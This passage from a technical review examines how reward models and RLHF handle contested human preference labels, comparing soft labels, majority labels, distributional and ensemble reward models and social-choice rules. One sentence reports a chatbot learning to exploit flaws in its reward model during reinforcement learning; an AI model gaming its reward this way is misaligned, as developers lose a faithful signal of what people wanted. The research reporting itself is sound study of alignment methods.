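An earlier experiment on preference pairs avoids the problem of unequal training sets. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) took pairs of summaries from TL;DR that more than one person had judged and made four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the most agreement, those with the least, a balanced range and a random sample. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

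On 1,267 new pairs, the model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the set with the least agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
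|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Most agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Filtering for agreement gave the best result on factual consistency, which measures whether a summary matches its source. It did worse than the balanced and random sets on coherence and relevance, which leave more room for judgment. One possible explanation is that disagreements about facts often come from mistakes, while disagreements about relevance contain useful information. The evidence is weak, though, because the random and balanced sets had similar mixtures of agreement, yet their correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Chance may explain much of the variation in the table.

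The poor result for comparisons with the least agreement doesn't show that value conflicts make bad training data. In one of the paper's examples, 22 people split evenly over two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. Gooding and Mansoor also cite an earlier finding that researchers agreed on 65–80% of such comparisons at first but on about 95% after discussing them, so few of those disagreements can have come from firmly held values.

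### Soft labels against majority labels

Most direct comparisons of soft and majority labels use classification data instead of preference pairs. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with each kind of label on natural language inference, judging politeness and recognising objects in photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy, measured against the majority label, from 51.8% to 55.3% on natural language inference and made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

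Soft labels also brought the predictions closer to the annotators' vote shares. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the improvements in its detailed results are 13%, 16% and 32%. For inference, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. That is a large relative gain, but the model's uncertainty still only roughly predicted which items would divide people.

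*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) looks at contested and unanimous examples separately. Its dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each comment, three native speakers of its dialect judged whether it was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them.

Unusually, the researchers also showed annotators some comments twice, and on average annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. If all the changes were random slips, each label would have about a 3.4% chance of being a slip, and three people who really agreed would appear to disagree on about 10% of comments. Slips alone therefore can't explain disagreement on 34%. The annotators seem to have applied different standards. One of the three Moroccans called 33% of the comments sexist, and another called 55% sexist.

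Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. The three methods performed almost equally when scored against majority labels, averaging between 0.751 and 0.755 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the vote shares on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. Majority labels would usually have been the better choice for a developer who mainly cares about clear cases.

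Keeping the votes mostly made the models less certain in general, as it did with the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained. No method reliably identified the contested comments. The best AUROC was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple model based on which words appear in a comment. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) also found a trade-off, with hard labels giving the highest classification scores and soft labels better matching the annotators' uncertainty.

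### The border between hateful and offensive

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on nearly half of the posts. Of the 950 contested posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) divided annotators only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people draw this line in different places and that a majority vote silences whoever is outnumbered. But in the other 57%, at least one annotator chose "normal", so they disagreed about whether the post was hateful or offensive at all.

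The researchers trained three versions of BERT. The third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged their predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive border | 71% | 65% | 50% |

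Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method can't solve the problem and that annotators should use a graded scale of harm instead. However, their accuracy figures appear to treat the majority label as correct. A model that gave the minority more influence would then score lower, so the lack of improvement on contested posts is weak evidence on whether soft labels help. Averaging 106 predictions also lets the majority outvote the minority again. The fall in confidence is more informative, because the model trained on majority labels was the most certain when it was wrong.

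When two annotators chose different labels at the border, they had highlighted mostly the same words 58% of the time. Annotators who chose the same label overlapped no more than that on average, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation for many of the splits. But two people can highlight the same slur and still disagree because the instructions don't say clearly what counts as hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators are too few to separate real differences in standards from noise, since a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. The study therefore suggests a value conflict, but its title claims more than the data can establish.

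### Why majority labels leave models too confident

In Tao and colleagues' artificial example, correcting a network's confidence with majority labels made the network more overconfident about contested points. They found a related problem on four larger datasets. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with it.

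| Dataset | No correction | Corrected with majority labels | Corrected with vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| ChaosNLI (language inference) | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 |

People cast about 50 votes on each photograph and 100 on each language item. The researchers simulated annotators for the skin images, using typical rates of disagreement between dermatologists for ISIC 2019.

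Majority labels make the constant in temperature scaling too small, because treating every contested example as a clear win rewards high confidence. On the photographs, the best constant was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. If a model prefers one of two responses by a margin of 3, it starts out 95% confident. Dividing the margin by 2.03 lowers its confidence to 81%, and dividing by 3.18 lowers it to 72%.

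A more flexible correction didn't help if it still used majority labels. On ChaosNLI, for example, a version with many more adjustable parameters left a gap of 11.6 points instead of 10.6. Even after correction, the models' overconfidence grew steadily with annotators' disagreement.

Developers who have only majority labels can still narrow the gap. Tao and colleagues measured how far a network's average confidence in the majority label fell short of 100%, then spread that shortfall evenly over all possible answers. Using these softened labels reduced the gap on ChaosNLI to 4.2 points. But any method that divides all scores by one constant adds doubt to clear and contested examples alike. It can make average confidence more accurate without showing the model where people disagree.

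### What a majority-label test rewards

Suppose a test set has 100 preference pairs. Annotators agree on 70 of them and split 60-40 on the other 30. A decisive model gives the majority's choice a 95% probability on every pair. A second model does the same on the unanimous pairs, but on the contested pairs it gives the majority's choice 60%, matching the vote split. The table compares their scores on four tests. Lower log loss is better.

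| Test | Decisive model | Model that matches the split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels | 100% | 100% |
| Log loss against majority labels | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Log loss on unanimous pairs only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log loss against individual votes | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Accuracy doesn't reward the second model for recognising the disagreement, and log loss against majority labels penalises it for doing so. A test made up only of unanimous pairs can't distinguish the two models. So a good score on any of the first three tests isn't evidence that a method that discards dissent handles it well.

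The choice of test can change real rankings too. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in tweets, in which six people labelled each tweet. The team that came first when scored against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when scored against the vote shares.

Models with similar overall scores can also err in opposite directions on disputed content. In the Arabic data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 against majority labels and the better of the two specially trained models scored 0.77. But most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were flagging content that the annotators had not considered sexist, often religious advice on modest dress. The specially trained models more often missed implicit sexism, such as comments prescribing women's roles.

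Majority labels also depend on who does the labeling. Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the MultiPref pairs where each group agreed internally, and found that the two groups gave different labels 24% of the time, counting ties. Yet both groups ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order. Jha estimates that with ten models over the same range of quality, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are sound. The three automated judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

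Even research on disagreement can leave out the most divided cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses four datasets chosen for their diverging preferences, but discards every pair with a tied vote.

Scoring models against individual votes is also biased, because it rewards models for predicting careless mistakes as well as sincere disagreement. An average score can also hide a trade-off like the one in the Arabic data, where soft labels helped on contested comments but hurt on unanimous ones. Developers can show it by reporting scores for the two groups separately.

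## What should the model learn from a contested pair?

A soft label keeps the vote share but not why people disagreed or who preferred which response. Researchers have therefore tried changing how the vote share enters the loss, predicting a spread of opinions about each response, training several reward functions side by side, and putting the value at stake into the prompt.

### A soft label that acts like a weight

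With a soft label of 0.6, log loss pulls the flatmate pair towards a margin of 0.41 and holds it there. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the vote share differently. In the DPO formula, it replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities, and does the same for the rejected response with the weights swapped. After simplification, the loss for a vote share p is

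loss = −log σ((2p − 1) m)

where m is the ordinary DPO margin. The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a six-to-four vote and 0 for an even split. A 50-50 label therefore contributes no gradient, whereas under log loss it would pull the margin towards zero. The paper calls that pull unnecessary when two responses are equally good.

The next table gives the strength of the push towards helping in the flatmate case. A negative number is a push towards refusing.

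| Current margin | Majority label | Soft label, log loss | Soft label, geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 |

Geometric averaging starts with the same push as log loss with a soft label, but its push never reverses. At a margin of 3, it is slightly stronger than the push from the majority label. With enough training, the model would become certain about every pair that did not split exactly evenly. In effect, the method gives contested pairs a lower example weight and keeps the single winner, so the four votes for refusing slow training but don't set a point where it stops.

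It worked well in the paper's experiments, which fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. A larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels, wrote the responses that the trained models were compared against, and judged the results. The table shows win rates.

| Dataset | Majority label (DPO) | Soft label, log loss | Soft label, geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
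| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan (everyday plans) | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Log loss with soft labels came last on four of the five datasets. It did worst where most labels were close to an even split, which is where soft labels differ most from majority labels.

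Developers with only one vote per pair can't calculate a vote share at all. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated one by asking Llama-3 70B for its preference ten times. They then required a larger reward margin on pairs where the ten answers agreed:

loss = −log σ(m − c), with c = |votes for A − 5| / 5

The required gap c between the two responses' scores is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a six-to-four vote and 0 for a tie. This method also treats one response as the winner. When the two scores are equal, training still pushes them apart three quarters as strongly for a six-to-four pair as for a unanimous one.

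In a test of the method, three annotators estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The test is small, and ten samples from one language model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may differ from the disagreement among people. Padmakumar and colleagues present the method as a cheap substitute for collecting more votes.

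### Why fitting the votes gave worse text

In the PaLM experiments, the model trained on soft labels with log loss was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the AI rater would prefer, but it wrote the least preferred plans. DPO's accuracy at the same prediction task fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to 62% when one of the plans came from GPT-4.

The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text, and illustrates it with an artificial problem that has 100 possible actions. The training data cluster around two of them, one of which has a low reward. A reward function trained with soft labels and log loss fitted the preferences accurately, but when the researchers used it to adjust the original distribution of actions, the most likely action still had a low reward. DPO and geometric averaging exaggerated the differences in reward,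 which shifted more probability to better actions. The most likely action matters because the language models in the experiments always chose the most probable next word.

The flatmate pair shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to refuse as to help. With a soft label of 0.6 and a β of 1, training aims to multiply the odds of helping by 1.5, which leaves refusal six times as likely as helping. A chatbot that always gives its most likely response will refuse every time, although most annotators wanted it to help.

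With a smaller β of 0.1, however, the same soft label multiplies the odds by about 58, and helping becomes the more likely response. The artificial problem corresponds to a β of 1, so soft labels are only partly responsible for its result, which also depends on how strongly the reward can move the model. The poor results with real language models may have other causes, since DPO worked best on those models at a β of 0.1.

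The experiments also cannot show what happens to a minority's views. A label of 0.6 meant that one AI rater was unsure, not that people disagreed. The same rater chose the winners, so a model that always gave its preferred answer would do well. When the AI rater relabelled the original human datasets, most labels came out above 0.95, so the researchers had to construct new pairs to get labels closer to 0.5.

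A more literal way to match people is to train the chatbot to vary its answers as people do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to give each answer to a multiple-choice opinion question a probability equal to the share of Americans who chose it. On new questions, the average distance between the model's distribution and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But the model did worse on a general knowledge test. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on that test but cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

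These side effects may come from training on single letters and short phrases, and a larger model might not show them. Even without them, the approach suits simulated surveys better than advice. In the flatmate case, the chatbot would help in six conversations out of ten and refuse in four, so the same creditor could get different answers on different days.

### Mediocre responses and divisive ones

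Giving each response a single score also hides the difference between indifference and strong disagreement. Suppose annotators split evenly over two poems that nobody much likes or dislikes. They also split evenly over two responses to a moral question, each of which half of them admire and half find objectionable. The Bradley-Terry margin is zero for both pairs. Soft labels don't help, because they can only express disagreement by shrinking the margin.

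Distributional reward models are meant to tell such pairs apart. In the Gaussian version, a response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which measures how widely opinions about it vary. The predicted vote is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, does the job that the sigmoid does in Bradley-Terry. A 60% vote requires the expression in the outer brackets to be about 0.25. If both standard deviations are 1, the means must differ by 0.36. If both are 3, they must differ by 1.07.

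The vote fits either description. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that this problem remains no matter how many pairs people compare. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the predicted votes unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every mean. When the researchers trained a Gaussian model on votes alone, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and it performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

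Zhang and colleagues made more progress by using how strongly annotators felt. Their model treats a reward difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Doubling all the rewards would now predict more significant preferences, so their scale is no longer arbitrary. An older Gaussian method, which ignored both ties and strength, predicted annotators' choices on MultiPref only 53% of the time, 13 percentage points less than the new model, and was also worse at detecting diverging pairs.

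Their model also accounts for the fact that one person may judge two similar responses alike. The more annotators call a pair a tie, the higher the model sets the correlation between the two ratings. But this correlation can never be negative, and in a value conflict it often should be. Someone who thinks the chatbot should help with the flatmate request will probably rate the refusal poorly, and someone who thinks it should refuse will probably rate the helpful response poorly. The formula above has a similar weakness, because it treats the two ratings as unrelated.

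A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it describes two opposed camps badly. Zhang and colleagues' other distributional model avoids this by predicting what share of people will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the response is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s, so the result is large only if both shares are large. This model was the better detector on HelpSteer2, but it needs ratings of individual responses, which most preference datasets don't have.

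### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

The solution in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* needs less detail. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Together they sort responses into poor, middling and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of people who would put the response above each threshold. Then

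s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

Two thresholds give two equations in two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation, so each has exactly one solution. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the formulas distinguish a mediocre response from a divisive one as follows.

| Response | Poor | Middling | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0.8 |
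| Divisive | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 3.9 |

In a direct comparison, these two responses would split the vote evenly, and Bradley-Terry would give them the same score.

The researchers tested the method with several Llama models. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter version's accuracy on RewardBench. The anchors came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model used as a judge.

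| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% |

The gains on a second benchmark, PPE-P, were smaller and less consistent. After training on MultiPref, the model with DeepSeek anchors scored 58.2%, while Bradley-Terry with soft labels scored 59.3%. In reinforcement learning, a small chatbot trained on anchored rewards kept scoring well according to a separate, stronger reward model. When the chatbot was trained on rewards from majority-label Bradley-Terry or an unanchored Gaussian, its scores soon fell because it had learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

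These results don't establish that modelling human disagreement caused the improvement. The anchors added information about quality from a capable outside model, and the other reward models did not receive it. The anchors also contain no information about human disagreement. If Skywork gives a response a high score, the label is "good" even if 40% of people would call it poor. A fairer test would take the anchors from several people's ratings of each response, which HelpSteer2 already has.

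A developer who knows the standard deviation can use it to penalise divisive responses. One method tested in the paper scores each response by a low quantile, which is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. At the 10th percentile, the mediocre response in the table above scores −1.0 and the divisive one −5.1. Responses selected using lower quantiles scored better on the stronger reward model. But that model gives one score per response, so the test gives a response no credit for being loved by some people. In the flatmate case, both responses are divisive, and a low quantile would favour any third reply that nobody minds, even a useless one.

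### Several reward functions instead of one

An ensemble of reward functions can represent disagreement without a variance. Suppose a developer trains five functions for the flatmate request, and three score helping higher while two score refusing higher. Together they reproduce the six-to-four vote, although no single function represents the split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score a response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The functions can have unequal weights. An ensemble is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs, is at most ε.

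The paper's main theorem is that the number of functions needed is proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. A simple version of the argument is to draw k people at random and copy their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error on that pair is

p(1 − p) / k

which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points. Since random draws achieve this on average, at least one set of 25 must achieve it.

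Finding a good ensemble is harder, because nobody observes a person's complete preferences. Even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of responses, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The researchers therefore approximated one by training a reward model on the vote shares, then seven more in sequence, each on the errors that remained.

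They tried this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, TL;DR and PersonalLLM, whose votes come from reward models instead of people. Ensembles of two to four functions already had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic function could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at about six. A deterministic function is easy to beat because it has to treat the flatmate vote as unanimous, so its squared error is at least 0.4², or 0.16. An ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can predict 60%, but the comparison doesn't include one.

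The better argument for an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate chatbot on each function. The eight functions in each ensemble ranked the same 100 responses in clearly different ways. The developer could show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random according to the functions' weights. Each chatbot would behave consistently, so one would explain the lawful routes in response to the flatmate request and another would decline.

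But the functions need not correspond to the views of real groups. If 60% of people favour helping with the flatmate request and 60% favour helping to trace a lost relative, anywhere from 20% to 60% could favour both. A developer cannot tell how many do without knowing who cast which vote, and the paper acknowledges that infinitely many mixtures of preferences would produce the same votes. An ensemble can therefore match every vote share and still contain combinations of opinions that nobody holds.

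Another theorem describes how to remove functions with extreme judgments with only a limited loss of calibration. It is of little use where people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even a function that always matched the majority would disagree with a random annotator 37% of the time. To count as an outlier, a function would have to disagree more than twice as often, or over 74% of the time. The paper warns that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than mirroring the population, so choosing a single public behaviour is a separate problem.

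### Turning one contested pair into two clear ones

If a split comes from a difference in values, a developer can specify in the prompt which value the user puts first. The flatmate request then becomes two preference pairs, one in which the user puts practical help first and response A wins, and one in which the user puts other people's privacy first and response B wins. If the stated value explains the votes, both new pairs are nearly unanimous, so a majority label overrides few votes and does little harm.

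The added information has to explain why raters disagreed, though. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", Black and White raters leaned in different directions, but neither group was unanimous, so adding the rater's ethnicity to the prompt would replace one contested example with two. Descriptions of people's values are more promising.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, built a dataset of dilemmas in which the best choice depends on such a value. It covers four contrasts, such as taking or avoiding risks and competing or collaborating. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning, trains the model on both sides of a dilemma in the same step:

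loss = λ₁ × (loss on the first value's answer) + λ₂ × (loss on the opposite value's answer)

Each part is an ordinary imitation loss, and the prompt states which value applies. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B chose an answer that fit the stated value.

| Training | Told to follow the first value | Told to follow the opposite value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| Imitation, first value only | 85.3% | 35.3% |
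| Imitation, opposite value only | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| Imitation, both values | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| DPO, both values | 77.8% | 73.9% |
| Preference-paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% |

Training on one side made the model much worse at following the other, even when it was prompted to. Something similar could happen if a developer trains on the majority's answers to a contested question and later offers users a choice of values.

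Most of the improvement in the table came from training on examples of both sides. Putting the two sides in the same training step added about 5 percentage points to this model's average and 2 to Llama-3.1-8B's. On a second dataset, Llama scored 96.7% with or without this pairing. Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, scoring 60% with imitation on both values and 75% with the paired method.

Wang and colleagues also varied the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Giving one side zero weight produced poor results, but even a small weight improved them considerably. Equal weights worked best when the model had to select every answer that fitted the value. One would expect this if the prompt keeps the two sides apart, because they would then no longer compete for a single prediction, and the exact weight would matter much less than whether the model is trained on both sides.

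Because real users seldom state their values, the researchers also had the model infer a user's value from three of that user's earlier choices. They report a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users, but their results table lists the same figure as an accuracy score, so it is unclear which it is. They acknowledge that many real values don't divide into two opposites and depend more on the situation.

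### When a country disagrees with a general model

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, condition on country instead of a stated value. They use ratings from PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, starting each from an existing general-purpose reward model, which they call the global model. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they reduce the influence of the preferences that conflict most.

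The method, SCPO, has two steps. It first removes most of the pairs on which the country's annotator and the global model agree, since the model already knows those preferences. It then gives each remaining pair a weight. If P is the probability that the global model assigns to the annotator's choice, the standard weight is

weight = P / (1 − P), up to a maximum of 1

If the global model assigns a choice a probability of 40%, the choice has a weight of 0.67. At 10%, the weight is 0.11, and at 1% it is 0.01.

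Oh and colleagues argue that small disagreements are more likely to reflect subtle cultural differences and large ones are more likely to be errors or undesirable outliers. Some of their examples support this. The most extreme responses in the data included one that broke off into stray program code and another full of swearing. But the formula uses only the size of the disagreement, so it would treat a large disagreement caused by a firmly held local value the same way as an error.

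The researchers report accuracy on all of each country's pairs and separately on those where the annotator disagreed with the global model. The table shows averages over the seven countries for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs where the country disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
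| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

With the filter alone, the model learned to contradict the global model. It was right on most of the pairs where the country and the global model disagreed, but on only about a third of the pairs where they agreed. Adding the weights prevented this. The tuned version was the most accurate overall, 1.3 points above ordinary training, but it still went against the country's annotators on seven in ten of the pairs where they disagreed with the global model. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO was only 0.1 points better than ordinary training.

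Oh and colleagues see a very high score in the last column as a sign of a skewed model, so they don't regard the low scores there as a failure. In a second test, they compared the reward models' scores with national opinion surveys. Average similarity rose from 83% to 90%, but they included only four countries and left out two where they say ordinary training had worked better.

Suppose most annotators in one country want the chatbot to refuse the flatmate request, and the global model gives refusal a 10% chance of being preferred. Each of their votes would then count about a ninth as much as a vote for a response the global model favours. With a limited number of training steps, that country's model could easily keep recommending help. SCPO therefore suits a developer who wants small local adjustments to a general standard much better than one who wants to represent a country's distinctive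 values. Preference-paired fine-tuning has the opposite bias, since it teaches both sides equally well even if one rests on a mistake.

Tailoring answers to a user's stated values works best when the user also bears the consequences, as with advice about a risky career move. In the flatmate case, much of the risk falls on the former flatmate, who is not part of the conversation. A creditor and a stalker would both tell the chatbot that they put practical help first. The four annotators who voted to refuse were worried about the stalker, and a model that follows the user's stated value would ignore their objection when the user is a stalker.

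## Whose judgment should decide when the model must act?

A chatbot needs a default even if it can adapt to values that users state, because many users state none and some requests affect other people. When it receives the flatmate request, it has to help, refuse or do something in between. Even a reward model that predicts the 60-40 vote exactly doesn't determine which of these the chatbot should do.

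### How a 60-40 split becomes a single answer

With a soft label of 0.6, the reward model scores helping 0.41 higher than refusing. If reinforcement learning only maximised the expected score, the chatbot would learn to help every time, because any chance of refusing would lower the average. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that such training would "completely disregard any minority opinions". A 51-49 vote would have the same result. Researchers call this loss of the less favoured responses preference collapse.

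Developers limit the collapse with the penalty that keeps the model near its reference copy. If β is the strength of the penalty and m is the reward margin, the best possible model satisfies

odds of helping = reference model's odds × e^(m/β)

The table shows how often the chatbot would help with the flatmate request.

| Reference model helps | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 100% | 87% | 14% |
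| 50% of the time | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| 90% of the time | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |

Only one of these nine results matches the vote, because the penalty preserves the reference model's habits. If those habits are cautious and the penalty is strong, the majority's view nearly disappears.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different aim, preference matching, in which the chatbot gives each response the probability that the reward model implies. In principle, a bonus for varied output can achieve this. If the bonus equals the entropy of the model's responses, measured with natural logarithms, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. Here that is a 60-40 split, whatever the reference model did. The paper proposes this only for prompts that have no single correct answer, so a developer would need to recognise such prompts,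 which standard reward models do badly, and accept inconsistent answers to them.

### Training as an election

If the chatbot gives only one answer, the training method determines whose preference wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that analyses this choice with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a decision.

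When developers reduce each pair of responses to a majority label before training, they apply the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, regardless of the margins.

Training on every vote follows a different rule. If each response has its own adjustable score and there are unlimited votes on every pair, training ranks responses by their average share of the vote against the other responses. This ranking is called the Borda count. It results because the loss is lowest when the average share the model predicts for each response equals the average share it actually gets, which gives responses with larger shares higher scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied this old result to RLHF in 2024, for data that leave out relevant differences between annotators, which they call hidden context. A Borda count can rank responses differently from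 an average of how much people value them, so a developer who believes that training on pooled votes averages people's preferences may be mistaken.

MaxMin-RLHF, another method from 2024, is designed to protect the worst-off group. It sorts annotators into groups by their preferences, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the chatbot to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest.

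These rules can select different responses to the flatmate request if we add a third. Response C explains how to claim the unpaid rent in the small claims court but doesn't help find the address. Suppose the annotators fall into two camps that value the responses as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Response | Camp 1 (60% of people) | Camp 2 (40% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains lawful ways to find the address | 10 | 0 |
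| B: declines | 4 | 4 |
| C: explains the court claim only | 8 | 3.5 |

If each camp votes according to the Bradley-Terry model, A beats C 54-46 and B 61-39, and C beats B 74-26. Each rule then picks a different response.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests won (majority labels) | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Average share of the vote (every vote) | 57% | 33% | 60% | C |
| Score in the worse-off camp (MaxMin-RLHF) | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | B |

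Majority labels select the response that the smaller camp finds worthless. The Borda count selects a compromise, which Halpern and colleagues describe as its general tendency. Critics object that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A drawback of the worst-off rule here is that it lowers the score by four points for everyone in the larger camp to raise it by half a point for the smaller one. It would do the same if the smaller camp were 1% of the population.

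That rule also requires comparing satisfaction between camps, which votes can't measure. Subtracting 4 from all of camp 1's values would leave every vote unchanged, because votes depend only on the differences between a camp's own values. But camp 1 would then value the responses at 6, 0 and 4, and the worst-off rule would choose C instead of B. Any version of MaxMin-RLHF that learns from comparisons has to set a zero point for each group, and that choice can change which response wins.

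It also needs more information about each person than most datasets contain. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement, so no method can use such data to favour responses with broad appeal. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the different types of annotator.

Some newer methods skip the reward scores and train the chatbot to win as many comparisons as possible against any rival chatbot. Halpern and colleagues report that, as annotators become more reliable, no rule based on one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee higher average welfare in the worst case than these methods do. These methods vary the chatbot's answers when the votes form a cycle, with A beating C, C beating B and B beating A. The example has no cycle, so without a penalty the chatbot would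 always give response A.

### How example weights change the winner

Example weights are also part of the voting rule. In the example, no single set of scores fits all three vote shares, so fitting one pair better means fitting another worse. With every vote counted and equal weights, C ranks first. But if the A-C pair, the most evenly contested, has a weight above about 1.7, A ranks first. A developer who tripled that pair's weight to protect the minority would replace C, the compromise, with A, the response the minority likes least.

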